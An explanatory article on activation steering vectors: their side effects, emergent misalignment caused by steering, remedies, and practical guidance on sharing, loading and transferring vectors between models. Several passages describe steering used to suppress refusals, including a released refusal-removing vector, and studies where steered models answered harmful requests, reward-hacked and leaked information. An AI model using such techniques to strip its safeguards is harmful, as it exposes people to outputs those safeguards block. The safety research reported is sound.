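Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark for side effects of all kinds. It has 18 datasets covering nine areas, including bias, hallucination, reasoning, honesty, moral judgement and social behaviour, which here means habits such as flattering users or prolonging conversations. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five methods, to reduce hallucination, bias or refusal. They then measured every area they had not tried to change:

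entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (steered score − original score)²)

Here n is the number of datasets outside the target area. Squaring the changes keeps gains in one area from cancelling losses in another. If three scores change by 6, −6 and 0 points, the average change is zero, but the entanglement is √(72/3), or about 4.9 points.

Reasoning changed little, with entanglement below 2% whatever the target. Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, by more than 10% on Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% on the other two models. A standard test of general ability mostly measures reasoning, so it could miss the largest side effects.

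The worst effects often came from suppressing refusal, which is a deliberate jailbreak, but steering meant to improve a model also had unintended effects. Reducing hallucination pushed Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, and the largest shifts in either direction were over 20 points. On Llama, steering against answers that contradict the source text also partly jailbroke the model and made it more biased and worse at moral judgement. On Qwen, reducing one kind of bias could increase another. The side effects depended on the combination of model, method and target, so finding none on one model doesn't show that another will be unaffected.

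Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as an explanation, but only as a hypothesis, and their experiments don't test it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code also made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect.

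To get their vectors, they fine-tuned six models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on insecure code instead of using contrastive pairs. They then ran the same coding requests through each original model and its fine-tuned copy. They subtracted the original's average activations from the copy's to get the average shift that the training caused, and added that shift to the original model at a few middle layers with a strength of 3.

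To see how far the misbehaviour spread, they used two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, which cover 16 categories such as disinformation, malware and financial advice. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent. These are the rates on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
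| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

On the HEx-PHI benchmark, the steered models gave harmful answers at rates from 15% to 62%. Qwen3.5-27B, the model that Cao and colleagues studied most closely, gave harmful answers in all 16 categories. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also raised the rate. Steering produced a higher rate than fine-tuning in every comparison, probably because a steering strength of 3 triples the shift that the training caused.

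The effect almost vanished at a strength of 1. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B with a different set of layers, one answer in 313 (0.3%) was misaligned at that strength, compared with 37% at 2.5. The rate fell to 0% at a strength of 5, but only because nearly all the text was incoherent. A vector from a model trained on secure code produced no misaligned answers at a strength of 3, and almost all of its answers were coherent. The exact rates are less certain than the pattern, since the paper reports both 23.3% and 33.6% for what appear to be the same settings.

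It is also debatable whether these tests measure emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues studied models that misbehave when asked innocent questions but may still refuse direct harmful requests. StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of harmful requests, so the results mainly show that the models fail to refuse such requests across many subjects.

Few people would accidentally make a vector from a model trained on insecure code, but some do use fine-tuned copies to make vectors, as with the capital-letters vector that Makwana used for comparison. The subtraction can capture side effects of the training along with the intended change. These side effects don't always carry over to the vector. The model trained on secure code gave misaligned answers to 10% of the StrongREJECT prompts, but its vector caused none.

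### Behaviours that a model has learned to link

Two behaviours can also be linked inside the model, so that steering towards one brings out the other even if their directions don't overlap. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links on purpose in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 generated documents about an invented character with two distinctive behaviours. One of these characters, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having friends. After training, the model showed almost no sign of either behaviour in its own answers.

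Hahm and colleagues then made a steering vector for only one behaviour in each pair. They tried it at many layers and strengths, and the other behaviour appeared too. To test whether overlapping directions caused this, they made a vector for the second behaviour and subtracted the first vector's component along it. The table shows the highest rates they found before and after.

| Steered towards | What else appeared | Highest rate | Highest rate without the overlap |
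|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

Removing the overlap made little difference, and the adjusted vectors could still bring out the intended behaviour every time, so comparing two vectors by cosine similarity can't rule out this kind of side effect. The same model, when not trained on the character documents, never showed the second behaviour under steering. Prompting the trained model for the first behaviour also brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers, so the link isn't specific to steering.

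These are peak rates, and the second behaviour appeared only within limited ranges of layers and strengths. The tests also seem to use ten questions per behaviour with one answer each, so a single answer would account for a 10-point difference. Ordinary training data rarely repeats one odd pairing across a thousand documents, so nobody yet knows how often it creates links this strong.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

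The simplest remedy is to avoid settings that disturb ordinary answers. Siu and colleagues measured how much each combination of layer and strength changed the model's next-token probabilities on everyday instructions, and discarded the combinations that changed them too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

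The study also tested conditional activation steering, which switches the vector on only for certain prompts. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, with about as little entanglement as the filter allowed. It also worked well for hallucination. It did worse for bias, because the test questions looked so much like ordinary instructions that the vector often switched on when it shouldn't have.

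Another approach is to subtract the part of the vector that causes harm. Subtracting the vector's overlap with the refusal direction reduced its average effect on harmful answers by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models Li and colleagues tested. Li and Kasneci instead use gradient descent to find the direction that does the most harm, then subtract the part of the vector that lies along it, as Azizi and colleagues did with sharp directions.

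Training adjusts the steering vector so that the steered model is at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered one. The adjusted vector must keep nearly the same effect on the trait, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests. Whenever the vector violates one of these constraints, training gives that constraint more weight. The method is called CAST, an acronym also used for conditional activation steering, but the two are unrelated.

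The table shows the share of harmful requests answered at a strength of 1, averaged over the three traits and over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | No steering | Ordinary vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

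Training used only three of the six jailbreaks and strengths of 0.5 or less, but the cleaned vectors also held up against the other three and at strengths up to 1.5. On average, they kept their full effect on the trait in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, and 88% of it in Qwen2.5-14B. The false refusal rate stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model's, even on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

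When Li and Kasneci removed both constraints for Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the model became less corrigible than it was without steering. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting two learned directions instead of one lowered harmful answers slightly further but cut the effect on the trait by more than half. The method needs a collection of harmful prompts and a new round of training for each vector, and it hasn't been tried on models with more than 14 billion parameters.

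For linked behaviours, Hahm and colleagues changed the model instead of the vector. They trained it to stop producing the unwanted behaviour, then fine-tuned it towards the other behaviour. The unwanted behaviour no longer appeared for any of the three characters. They did not test this with steering, and the method requires knowing in advance which behaviour to remove.

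## Why people share vectors and datasets, and what they publish

Steering vectors are easy to share because the files are tiny and whoever loads one already has the model. A DS4 steering file is about 0.7 MB, small enough to email. nsd12's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists a heavily quantised copy of the model at 80.8 GiB, more than 120,000 times as large. Someone who edits a model's weights has to upload the whole model again, and everyone who wants to try the edit has to download it.

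### What the recipient gains

A shared vector mainly saves the recipient work. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, a user called jukofyork makes vectors for fiction and records 15,000 activations per layer for each trait in each model. A writer who wants a gloomier narrator can load one of these vectors without writing any examples.

Sharing vectors also spares other users the computation needed to make them. Making a vector requires running the model over all the examples, which is slow on a home computer that can barely hold the model. gghfez used an H100 NVL, a data-centre GPU, to make the vectors in *Sorcerer_creative-writing-control-vectors* for a large model called SorcererLM-8x22b. The example command on that page loads them into a copy of the model with roughly 4-bit weights, which needs far less memory than the original. Each file holds 338,000 numbers,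 or about 1.4 MB at four bytes per number.

A recipient can also turn a vector down or off. antirez, who wrote DwarfStar 4, argues that the more people steer a model, the more they damage its abilities. On this view, it is better to steer while the model runs, at the lowest strength that works, than to download a model with the same change built in. Some software makes this more convenient than others. One llama.cpp user, who adjusts vectors while writing fiction, built a web page with a slider for each vector. The server had to restart after every change, so the user asked the developers for a way to set the strength without a restart.

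Publishing a vector lets researchers compare their own vectors against the same one. Makwana, for instance, could test word-based vectors for Qwen3-1.7B against the existing capital-letters vector without fine-tuning a model, and readers can run the same comparison.

### Pairs, vectors or both

What the recipient can do depends on which parts of the work the publisher releases.

| What the publisher releases | What the recipient can do | What is still missing |
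|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pairs | Read the examples, correct them, and compute a vector for any open-weight model | A vector that is ready to use, and settings for it |
| A computed vector | Steer one particular model straight away | Any way to see what the vector contrasts, or to remake it for another model |
| Pairs and vector, with layers and strength | Steer straight away, repeat the publisher's tests, and adapt the vector to other models | Settings for those other models |

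Pairs stay useful for longer than vectors, because a vector fits only the model it came from and people change models often. The developers of DwarfStar, as the project is now called, warn that they may remove a model when a better replacement arrives. Anyone who then switches can't use the old model's vectors, but can compute new ones from the same pairs.

*Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a page at the University of Utah, describes three datasets of paired answers, published without finished vectors. One contrasts concise with wordy answers (994 pairs), another positive with negative answers (1,059), and the third formal with informal answers (1,000). Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and in the conciseness set they have the same meaning. The creators have used the datasets in two of their own papers, one on corrupted examples and one on steering several traits at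 once. The CC BY 4.0 licence lets anyone reuse the pairs if they credit the creators.

Anyone can contribute to PSYCTL's *Community Datasets Registry* by generating a dataset with the tool, uploading it to Hugging Face and asking the maintainers to add a row to a table. The upload command writes a description page that records the trait, the model that wrote the replies, the number of samples and the source of the conversations. The dataset stores each situation and its two replies as separate fields, without a chat template, so recipients can format them for whichever model they use.

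The registry lists only two steering datasets, both in Korean and uploaded by the same account. One has 100 samples for extroversion, and the other has 500 for rudeness. Both carry an MIT licence, but the table gives no licence for the Korean conversations they came from. Anyone republishing the datasets would need to check whether the MIT licence covers those conversations.

People also share finished vectors. PSYCTL's *LLM Personality Steering with Psychology* offers five. Four are for Llama 3.1 8B and cover agreeableness, neuroticism, an "awfully sweet" personality and a paranoid one. The fifth is a Korean version of the "awfully sweet" vector for a different model. The software accepts steering strengths from −3 to 3 and can give the steered model a standard personality questionnaire, so users can check whether, for example, its agreeableness score rises.

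Rotalabs' *Steering Vectors for LLM Behavior Control* lists seven vectors for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three of the vectors strengthen refusal of harmful requests. The other four make a model follow system instructions over the user's, avoid unnecessary tool use or express uncertainty. Each layer has its own vector file and a small text file of metadata. The table lists exact layers for four vectors and only "multiple" for the other three.

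### File formats and the programs that load them

llama.cpp stores models in a format called GGUF, and the same format can hold a control vector, with a separate list of numbers for each layer. The manual page from Debian, a Linux distribution, describes three options. `--control-vector` loads a file at its default strength, and `--control-vector-scaled` takes a file and a strength. Users can repeat either option to combine several vectors. `--control-vector-layer-range` limits them to certain layers.

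Support for newer models sometimes lags. According to NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416*, developers added control vector support for Qwen3.5 and all the other models that still lacked it in a 2026 update. Until then, llama.cpp users couldn't apply a vector to those models, even one made for them.

repeng can export its vectors to GGUF, so a person can make a vector in Python and hand it to someone who has only llama.cpp. Researchers more often stay in Python. The steering-vectors library, which *Steering vectors for transformer language models in Pytorch / Huggingface* introduces, computes and applies vectors for many model families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Vectors from Python tools often come as PyTorch files, which can hide malicious code, or as safetensors files, which can't. llama.cpp users have to convert either kind.

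DwarfStar 4 uses an even simpler format. Its steering file is a list of 176,128 numbers with no label for the model or the trait. The script that creates it writes those details to a separate JSON file, so someone who receives only the steering file has just the file name to suggest what the numbers are for.

### The creative-writing vectors

jukofyork's vectors cover eight contrasts. Five concern character and outlook: empathy and sociopathy, honesty and Machiavellianism, humility and narcissism, compassion and sadism, optimism and nihilism. The other three concern style, such as plain or ornate language.

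For each contrast, jukofyork wrote five system prompts for one end, five for the other and five neutral ones, such as "You are a storyteller." The model processed about 1,000 story ideas under each of the 15 prompts, which gives the 15,000 activations per layer. jukofyork wanted so many because the method estimates how the numbers in an activation vary together. This takes at least one sample per number, and each activation has about 4,000 to 12,000 numbers, depending on the model.

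The neutral prompts show which way each end moves the model. Suppose that, compared with a neutral prompt, an optimistic one shifts an activation by (2, 1, 3) and a nihilistic one shifts it by (−2, 1, 0). The mean difference is (4, 0, 3), which includes the third number even though only the optimistic prompt changed it. jukofyork instead multiplies the two shifts, which gives −4, 1 and 0 when done one number at a time. Only the first product is negative, so the prompts move only the first number in opposite directions. The full method also multiplies different numbers from the two shifts and looks for the direction in which the shifts are most opposed. jukofyork estimates that the first direction it returns is the right one about 90% of the time.

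In version 3.0, each contrast also has a "debias" vector, which offsets the model's existing lean, for instance towards happy endings. Users must load it along with the vector for either end of the contrast. PromptLayer's *creative-writing-control-vectors-v3.0* lists support for models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, an Apache 2.0 licence and 246,637 downloads.

jukofyork also makes vectors on request. In a thread for this purpose, jukofyork, in *Model suggestions and requests*, declines merged models, which people create by combining the weights of several others. One reason is that it is often nearly impossible to find the correct chat template for them.

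Even a careful publisher can get the settings wrong. jukofyork once uploaded a set of vectors that needed a strength of 0.5 after earlier sets had used 1, and added a note about the mistake. A user who missed the note and used the usual strength of 1 would have steered the model twice as hard as intended.

Other people have extended the collection. gghfez used jukofyork's code to make vectors for SorcererLM and later for Gemma 3. As a warning, *gemma-3-control-vectors* shows what happens when nihilism is turned up too high. Asked for a short uplifting story about a girl walking home from work, the model begins with a chipped heel, lukewarm coffee and "vacant stares".

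### A flaw that a reader found in published examples

Publishing the examples lets other people find mistakes in them. *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a post on LessWrong, describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B. The positive texts include a note saying that a script will check whether the model's answer is correct, while the note in the negative texts says that a person will rate how good the answer is. Steering towards the positive texts made the model more Machiavellian and more willing to take violent actions in test scenarios.

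A reader noticed that the two notes differ in two ways: who grades the answer, and whether the grade rewards correctness or overall quality. To separate them, the reader recorded activations under all four combinations: a machine grading correctness (MC), a machine grading quality (MQ), and a human grading each (HC and HQ). Two directions follow from the averages:

evaluator = ½[(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]

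criterion = ½[(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]

Adding the two directions together cancels out HC and MQ and leaves MC − HQ, the contrast in the original post. The reader's version of that contrast had a cosine similarity of 0.863 with the original vector, despite using 48 tasks instead of 270 and three wordings instead of 12. The original vector's similarity was 0.661 with the evaluator direction and 0.757 with the criterion direction, so it contained a good deal of both.

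The reader then removed the overlap between the two directions and steered with each one at a strength of 0.3. On a measure of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), the original vector scored 32, the evaluator direction 30, the criterion direction 16 and a random vector 14, so this effect seems to depend on who does the grading. The other tests are harder to interpret because steering in an arbitrary direction can cause large changes. In one scenario, the model leaked information in 48% of runs with the random vector and 94% with the same vector reversed.

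The reader posted the code, and another researcher has cited the exchange. If the post had included only the finished vector, nobody could have seen that its label covered two different contrasts.

### How much sharing goes on

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and the popular ones get millions of downloads a month, while shared vectors reach far fewer people. The table adds three releases to those above. *constraint-carrier* has directions for three small Qwen3 models, including the 1.7B model that Makwana used. *Vivy1* includes a vector for Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. schnapper79's *control_vectors* contains GGUF files with no description.

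| Publisher or release | What it contains | Licence | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| jukofyork, version 3.0 | Writing vectors for many models | Apache 2.0 | 246,637, undated |
| gghfez | Writing vectors for SorcererLM | – | 651 a month, early 2025 |
| schnapper79 | Undescribed vectors | – | 90 a month, late 2025 |
| *Vivy1* | A vector for Gemma 4 E4B, with test reports | – | 11 a month, 2026 |
| Rotalabs | Seven behaviour vectors | MIT | – |
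| PSYCTL | Five personality vectors | – | – |
| PSYCTL | Two sets of pairs | MIT | – |
| *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* | Three sets of pairs | CC BY 4.0 | – |

The figure for jukofyork's vectors, about a quarter of a million, is much larger than the rest, but it overstates the number of users because Hugging Face counts each GGUF file separately. Someone who downloads the debias vector and both ends for each of the eight contrasts adds 24 downloads, and doing the same for a second model adds another 24. The count also has no date, so it is a poor measure of how many people use the vectors now.

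### DwarfStar 4

In May 2026, steering briefly reached a larger audience. antirez, the creator of the Redis database, had written DwarfStar 4, a program that ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on computers with 96 or 128 GB of memory, in about a week with help from GPT-5.5. Ecosyste.ms recorded 7,106 GitHub stars (user bookmarks) for it by 11 May. antirez reported using a local model for serious work for the first time, on tasks that would normally have gone to Claude or GPT, and said steering allowed the model to be used "with more freedom".

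The project included code for making and applying vectors but only one example dataset, the 100 pairs of terse and detailed prompts. Goedecke called this example a toy, since a prompt can do the same thing. antirez agreed, but he didn't think the method itself was a toy, because he had used it with other pairs to remove the model's refusals completely.

antirez did not publish that vector. Anyone who could write suitable pairs and follow the guide could already make one, antirez reasoned, but it was less clear that people who would only copy and paste should have a model without refusals. Publishing the tool but not the file leaves a small barrier, which lasts until somebody else publishes a vector of their own.

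One project distributes a refusal-removing vector for the July version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its makers report no refusals on sets of cybersecurity prompts. The file is 478 KB, compared with 157 GB for the model. Its metadata marks the vector as meant for projection. The format requires software that can't project to reject the file, because adding the vector would have a different effect. People can also download copies of the model with refusals already edited out of the weights. One bug report came from a user who was steering such a copy with a homemade "uncertainty" vector.

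DwarfStar has since added support for the larger DeepSeek V4 PRO and for GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. As of mid-2026, steering didn't yet work with GLM 5.2, according to the project's README.

### Goedecke's doubts

In the same post, Goedecke gives reasons why steering has remained a niche technique. The big labs don't need it because they can train a model to behave differently. Outside the labs, only people who run open-weight models can steer, and until recently Goedecke thought none of those models were good enough to be worth the effort. Even these people can control most things they might want to change more finely with a prompt than with a vector.

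Goedecke considers what steering might do that a prompt can't. One candidate is raising a model's intelligence, because telling a current model it is an expert no longer helps. But a direction for something so complex might involve nearly everything in the model. Goedecke imagines replacing GPT-2's activations at every layer with those of a much stronger model with the same architecture. The answers would improve, but only because the stronger model was producing them. Another candidate is adding knowledge that would fill much of a prompt, such as the contents of a large codebase. Goedecke thinks this would probably need fine-tuning, though a vector "at least seems possible".

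A prompt is also easier to share than a vector. It works with any model, including those behind an API, and people can read it before they use it. These are good reasons to use a prompt for ordinary requests, such as shorter answers. In most tests that compare the two, prompts do at least as well as ordinary vectors.

Refusal is the main exception, as antirez and other readers told Goedecke, because steering can remove it and a prompt can't. In a milder example, gghfez found SorcererLM somewhat difficult to steer by prompting and said the vectors "solved it". This is one user's impression, though gghfez was able to try both methods.

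The refusal example shows that steering is useful, but not that people need to share vectors for it, because they can already download models with the refusals edited out. The case for sharing a vector depends on antirez's argument that steering at run time does less damage than editing the model. This is plausible, since a user can switch the vector off when it isn't needed, but antirez gave no measurements.

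Goedecke expected any practical applications to appear within six months, a period that ended in November. He also wondered whether people would soon rush to extract features from popular models on release, as they already rush to make quantised copies. Refusal vectors have appeared, but there is little sign of a wider library.

### What a release should state

Most of the problems that recipients run into come from details that the publisher knew and didn't write down. A good release includes all of these:

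| Detail | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A vector for one version may not suit the next. *Vivy1* identifies the model by a digest, a code computed from the file, so the recipient can check for an exact match. |
| Chat template | The vector comes from text in one particular format, and for merged models even jukofyork often couldn't find the right one. |
| Layers and token position | Activations from different tokens can give very different directions. |
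| Operation and sign | llama.cpp adds a vector and DwarfStar 4 projects, so a positive strength has opposite effects. |
| Strength | The usual default may be far too strong, as with jukofyork's mislabelled set. |
| The pairs, and how they became a vector | Without them, nobody can check what the vector contrasts or remake it for another model. |
| Licence | It should cover the source texts as well as the finished dataset. |
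| Test results | They should include the unsteered model, a random vector, a plain prompt and the side effects on refusal. |

Two vectors can have the same name, model and layer and still be unrelated if they were extracted from different token positions, a detail that is easy to overlook. *constraint-carrier* includes directions for the same trait computed in two ways, one from the activation at the last token and the other from the largest value in each dimension across all tokens. The typical angle between the two was 88 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.03). It also includes a file that records how each direction was extracted, and warns users to check that file before loading anything.

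## Using a vector that someone else made

Someone who downloads a steering vector still has to fit it to a model and a program. In llama.cpp, this can be done in one command (the file names are made up):

```
llama-cli --model my-model.gguf --control-vector-scaled gloomy.gguf 0.5 --control-vector-layer-range 10 20
```

This applies the vector to layers 10 through 20 at a strength of 0.5. Without the layer range, llama.cpp steers every layer the file covers. The syntax can differ between versions, and `llama-cli --help` prints the current one.

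### What has to match

The vector must have the same hidden size as the model. This is the easiest mismatch to catch, because a program can't add 4,096 numbers to 3,584. A vector of the right size from the wrong model can be added, but it tends to damage the answers instead of shifting them towards the intended trait. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have a hidden size of 4,096, and in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added each model's vectors directly to the other. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, Llama 2 gave the refusing option an average probability of 74% without steering, 89% with its own vector and 45% with Llama 3.1's. They tested seven traits in both directions, and 13 of the 14 results were between 44% and 57%, about what guessing between two options would give.

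Layer numbers can differ by one between programs. Some count the embedding as layer 0, and others give that number to the first layer after it, so "layer 16" can mean either of two neighbouring layers. If the effect is weaker than the publisher describes, a user can try the layers on either side.

Users should apply the same chat template as the publisher. A wrong template also harms the unsteered model, which may ignore the question or write the user's next message. Users can therefore tell a wrong template from a bad vector by first running the model without the vector.

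Finally, the program has to steer the same tokens in the same way, because the choice of tokens can greatly affect the result. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) found that steering only the last token didn't change accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, at any strength. Steering every token reduced accuracy from 80% to 36%.

### Failures without an error message

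If a user loaded several vector files and the last layer number differed between them, older versions of llama.cpp used the first file and silently skipped the rest. The fault was easy to miss because the user still saw some steering.

Vectors had no effect on some models in llama.cpp. It had separate code for each model family, and the code for some families, including Qwen2 and Cohere's Command-R, left out the step that adds the vector. In 2024, the developers fixed this for the affected families and moved the step into one shared function. The code for newer families such as Qwen3.5 also lacked this step until the 2026 update.

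A few short runs can reveal these faults. They work best at a temperature of 0, which makes the model pick the most probable token every time, so differences between runs don't come from chance.

| Run | What should happen | Likely cause if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | A normal answer | Wrong chat template or a damaged copy of the model |
| An absurd strength, such as 1,000 | Gibberish | The program is ignoring the vector |
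| Several vectors, then the same ones in reverse order | Nearly the same text, because order doesn't affect a sum | The program is skipping some of the files |
| The publisher's strength | The trait appears and the text stays fluent | Wrong model version, layers, sign or operation |

None of these runs would show that a program handles the vector differently by design. For example, llmixer's *ExllamaV2-Control-Vectors* is a wrapper that adds support for control vectors to ExLlamaV2, a program for running quantised models on graphics cards. After adding the vector, the wrapper rescales the activation to its original length. Adding (4, 0) to the activation (0, 3) gives (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so the wrapper shrinks it to (2.4, 1.8), which has a length of 3.

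Both results point in the same direction, and most current models normalise an activation's length before each layer processes it, so the next layer receives the same input either way. But rescaling changes the effect of later additions. If the next layer adds (0, 2), the result is (4, 5) without rescaling and (2.4, 3.8) with it, so the trait makes up a smaller part of the rescaled activation. If the program instead adds the steering vector again, the results are (8, 3) and (6.4, 1.8), and the trait makes up a larger part. The same file and strength can therefore have a stronger or weaker effect than in llama.cpp.

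If the publisher's strength seems wrong in one program and right in the other, the cause may be that the two programs use different quantised copies of the model, so the wrapper's code or change history is a more reliable guide to whether it rescales. Rescaling may be an improvement. According to *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a post on LessWrong, methods that rotate an activation without changing its length have beaten plain addition on several benchmarks. The post adds that the earlier work didn't properly test whether keeping the exact length is necessary.

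### Moving a vector between versions of a model

A vector made for one version of a model often works on a closely related one, because fine-tuning may change the weights very little. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues tested this in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2025). Their vectors represent instructions, such as answering in JSON or in lowercase. Each vector is the mean difference in activations between requests with and without the instruction. In four instruction-tuned models, adding the vector when the request lacked the instruction raised the share of answers that followed it from about 10% to about 30%.

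Stolfo and colleagues took vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the base versions, which have only learned to continue text. Both base models followed format instructions better, whether or not the prompt also stated them. On the 2B model, the borrowed vectors worked better than vectors computed from the base model itself. The researchers had expected that a model trained to follow instructions might represent instructions more effectively. A borrowed vector for conciseness also shortened the 9B base model's answers, with a larger effect at higher strengths.

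These tests cover one family of models and one direction of transfer. Someone who downloads a vector is more likely to have a further fine-tuned copy of the model it came from. The closest evidence for that case is in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which swapped vectors trained to improve mathematics between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* measured the gain from each swap as a fraction of the gain from the model's own vectors. Most swaps gave a worthwhile gain, but the vectors were trained rather than computed from contrastive pairs.

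### Quantised copies

Many people who download vectors run quantised models, while the publisher may have computed the vectors with full-precision weights. Bhandari and Wade used the same contrastive pairs to compute mean-difference vectors at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 8-bit vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the full-precision ones, and the 4-bit vectors had 0.945 to 0.990. Even at 0.945, the 4-bit vector's component along the full-precision vector is almost 95% of its length, and its component at right angles is about 33%.

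This suggests that a full-precision vector should work on a quantised copy, but Bhandari and Wade left that test for later. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, ran such a test on two models with about 2 billion parameters each, using a more complicated steering method to reduce toxic text. The method sorts activations into clusters, gives each cluster its own shift, and mixes the shifts for each token. Makarov fitted it at full precision and moved it to a 4-bit model. The transferred version did not leave significantly more toxicity than a version fitted on the 4-bit model itself. The 95% confidence intervals allow for an increase of at most 14% of the toxicity that ordinary mean-difference steering leaves. A single vector has fewer parts that rounding could disturb, so it will probably transfer too.

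Neither study used llama.cpp's own quantised formats. Users may also need to adjust the publisher's steering strength. Bhandari and Wade's quantised models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the full-precision strength to produce the same effect on sentiment.

Quantisation can also make a model perform worse, which a user might blame on the vector. Without steering, Mistral 7B correctly answered 54.5% of a set of school mathematics problems at full precision, 48% at 8 bits and 36.5% at 4 bits. The other three models lost only 2 to 5 points at 4 bits.

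### Moving a vector to a different model

For unrelated models, Huang and colleagues translate the vector first. They run both models on the same texts and find the matrix T that best turns one model's activations into the other's:

T = argmin ‖B − AT‖

Each row of A is the source model's activation for one text, and the same row of B is the target model's activation for that text. Multiplying the source's steering vector by T gives a vector for the target. For example, if each activation has two numbers, T might have rows (0, 2) and (1, 0). It would then turn the activation (3, 1) into (1, 6) and the steering vector (2, 0) into (0, 4). T doesn't have to be square, so the models can have different hidden sizes.

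The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 7B gave to the answer with the trait, using vectors from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Trait | No steering | Llama 2's own vector | Llama 3.1's vector, untranslated | Translated, T from the same trait's pairs | Translated, T from another trait's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 30% | 75% | 48% | 75% | 80% |
| Corrigibility | 64% | 91% | 56% | 91% | 84% |
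| Hallucination | 81% | 90% | 52% | 90% | 87% |
| Preferring quick rewards | 75% | 73% | 54% | 74% | 65% |

The close match between the model's own vectors and those translated with the same trait's pairs is partly guaranteed by the method. If T correctly converts the activation for every text, it also converts the average difference between the positive and negative texts into almost the same vector that the target model would have produced from those pairs. Anyone who has the pairs can compute that vector directly, without T.

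The test in the last column is more useful because it shows what a recipient could do without the trait's pairs, but its results are less reliable. In the tests on harmful requests, translated vectors made 88% to 98% of answers harmful when T came from the trait's own pairs, but only 32% to 94% when it came from another trait's pairs. Without steering, at most 4% of answers were harmful.

Huang and colleagues report 4 failures in 216 cases with matching pairs and 17 in 216 with pairs for another trait, but their tables list 108 results for each. In those tables, the translated vector did worse than no steering in 10 cases with matching pairs and 22 with pairs for another trait. The target model's own vector also did worse than no steering in all 10 of the matching-pair cases, so translation wasn't the cause there.

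Translation can also work from a small model to a large one. A vector from Qwen2 0.5B made 88% of Qwen2 7B's answers harmful, although it made at most 54% of the small model's answers harmful. Huang and colleagues chose the steering strengths for these tests by hand.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Plato's Key* that an even simpler translation, using only a rotation and one overall scale, works for facts. They tested it on 12 base models from eight families. In one example, they gave a model the text "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its activation at "Germany" with another model's translated activation for "France". The answer changed from Berlin to Paris. Such swaps succeeded in a median of 41% of cases, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the same model. Translating through a third model kept a median of 99% of the direct translation's accuracy. If this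 also held for steering vectors, users could translate every model to and from one reference model instead of fitting a translation for each pair. But these experiments swapped facts, and a vector for sycophancy may not transfer as well.

### Strengths from another model

A strength that works on one model may not work on another, even if both vectors have the same length. For each of four models, Bhandari and Wade made a vector of length 1 for wordier reasoning. They looked for the range of strengths at which the model almost always finished its answer without starting to repeat itself.

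| Model | Average length of an activation | Usable strengths | Highest usable strength divided by activation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | −40 to 40 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403 | −200 to 200 | 0.50 |

The highest usable strength is 50 times greater for Gemma than for Mistral. Dividing each strength by the length of a typical activation in that model removes most of the difference, but the results still vary almost sixfold. The calculation therefore gives only a starting point for tests on a new model.

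Steering can also fail abruptly past a certain strength. With a negative strength, the models shortened their answers by at most 12% to 30%. At slightly more negative strengths, they returned nothing. If a user wants a little more effect than the publisher's setting gives, it is safer to raise the strength in small steps.

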